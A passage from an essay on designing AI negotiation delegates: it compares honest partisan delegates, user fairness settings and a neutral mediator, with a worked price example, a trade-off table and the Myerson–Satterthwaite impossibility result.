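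Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that such settings should include explicit questions, such as whether the delegate may claim to have another offer. A dial from "fair" to "profitable" would let Ana avoid thinking about what she is asking for. Many people will never open the settings, so the company's default will apply to them. If principals keep choosing the least generous agents, as they did in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, companies will have a commercial reason to make that default tough.

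A neutral mediator could decide the division instead of the delegates. If Ana's delegate privately reports $12,000 and Ben's reports $14,000, the mediator can set the price at $13,000 without revealing either figure. This gives them equal gains in money. To compare their gains in well-being, the mediator would also need evidence of both people's wealth and stakes.

| Design | What it needs to know | Main weakness |
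|---|---|---|
| Honest but partisan delegate | Its principal's preferences, limit and wishes about disclosure | Skilled delegates still beat weak ones |
| Fairness setting | The same, plus how fair the principal wants to be and either the other side's likely gain or a public price | Principals may choose not to be fair |
| Neutral mediator | Both sides' limits, plus their wealth and stakes if it weighs well-being | Both sides gain by misreporting |

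If Ana's delegate reports a minimum of $13,500 instead, the midpoint rises to $13,750 and she gains $750. But if Ben's delegate also lies and reports a maximum of $12,500, the mediator finds no acceptable price, and they lose a deal worth $2,000 in total. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator can guarantee every worthwhile sale in situations like this, where each side's limit is private, both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money.

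The mediator would do better if neither delegate could lie, which is a reason to combine it with the honest but partisan design. But an honest delegate can still pass on a false minimum that Ana gave it.
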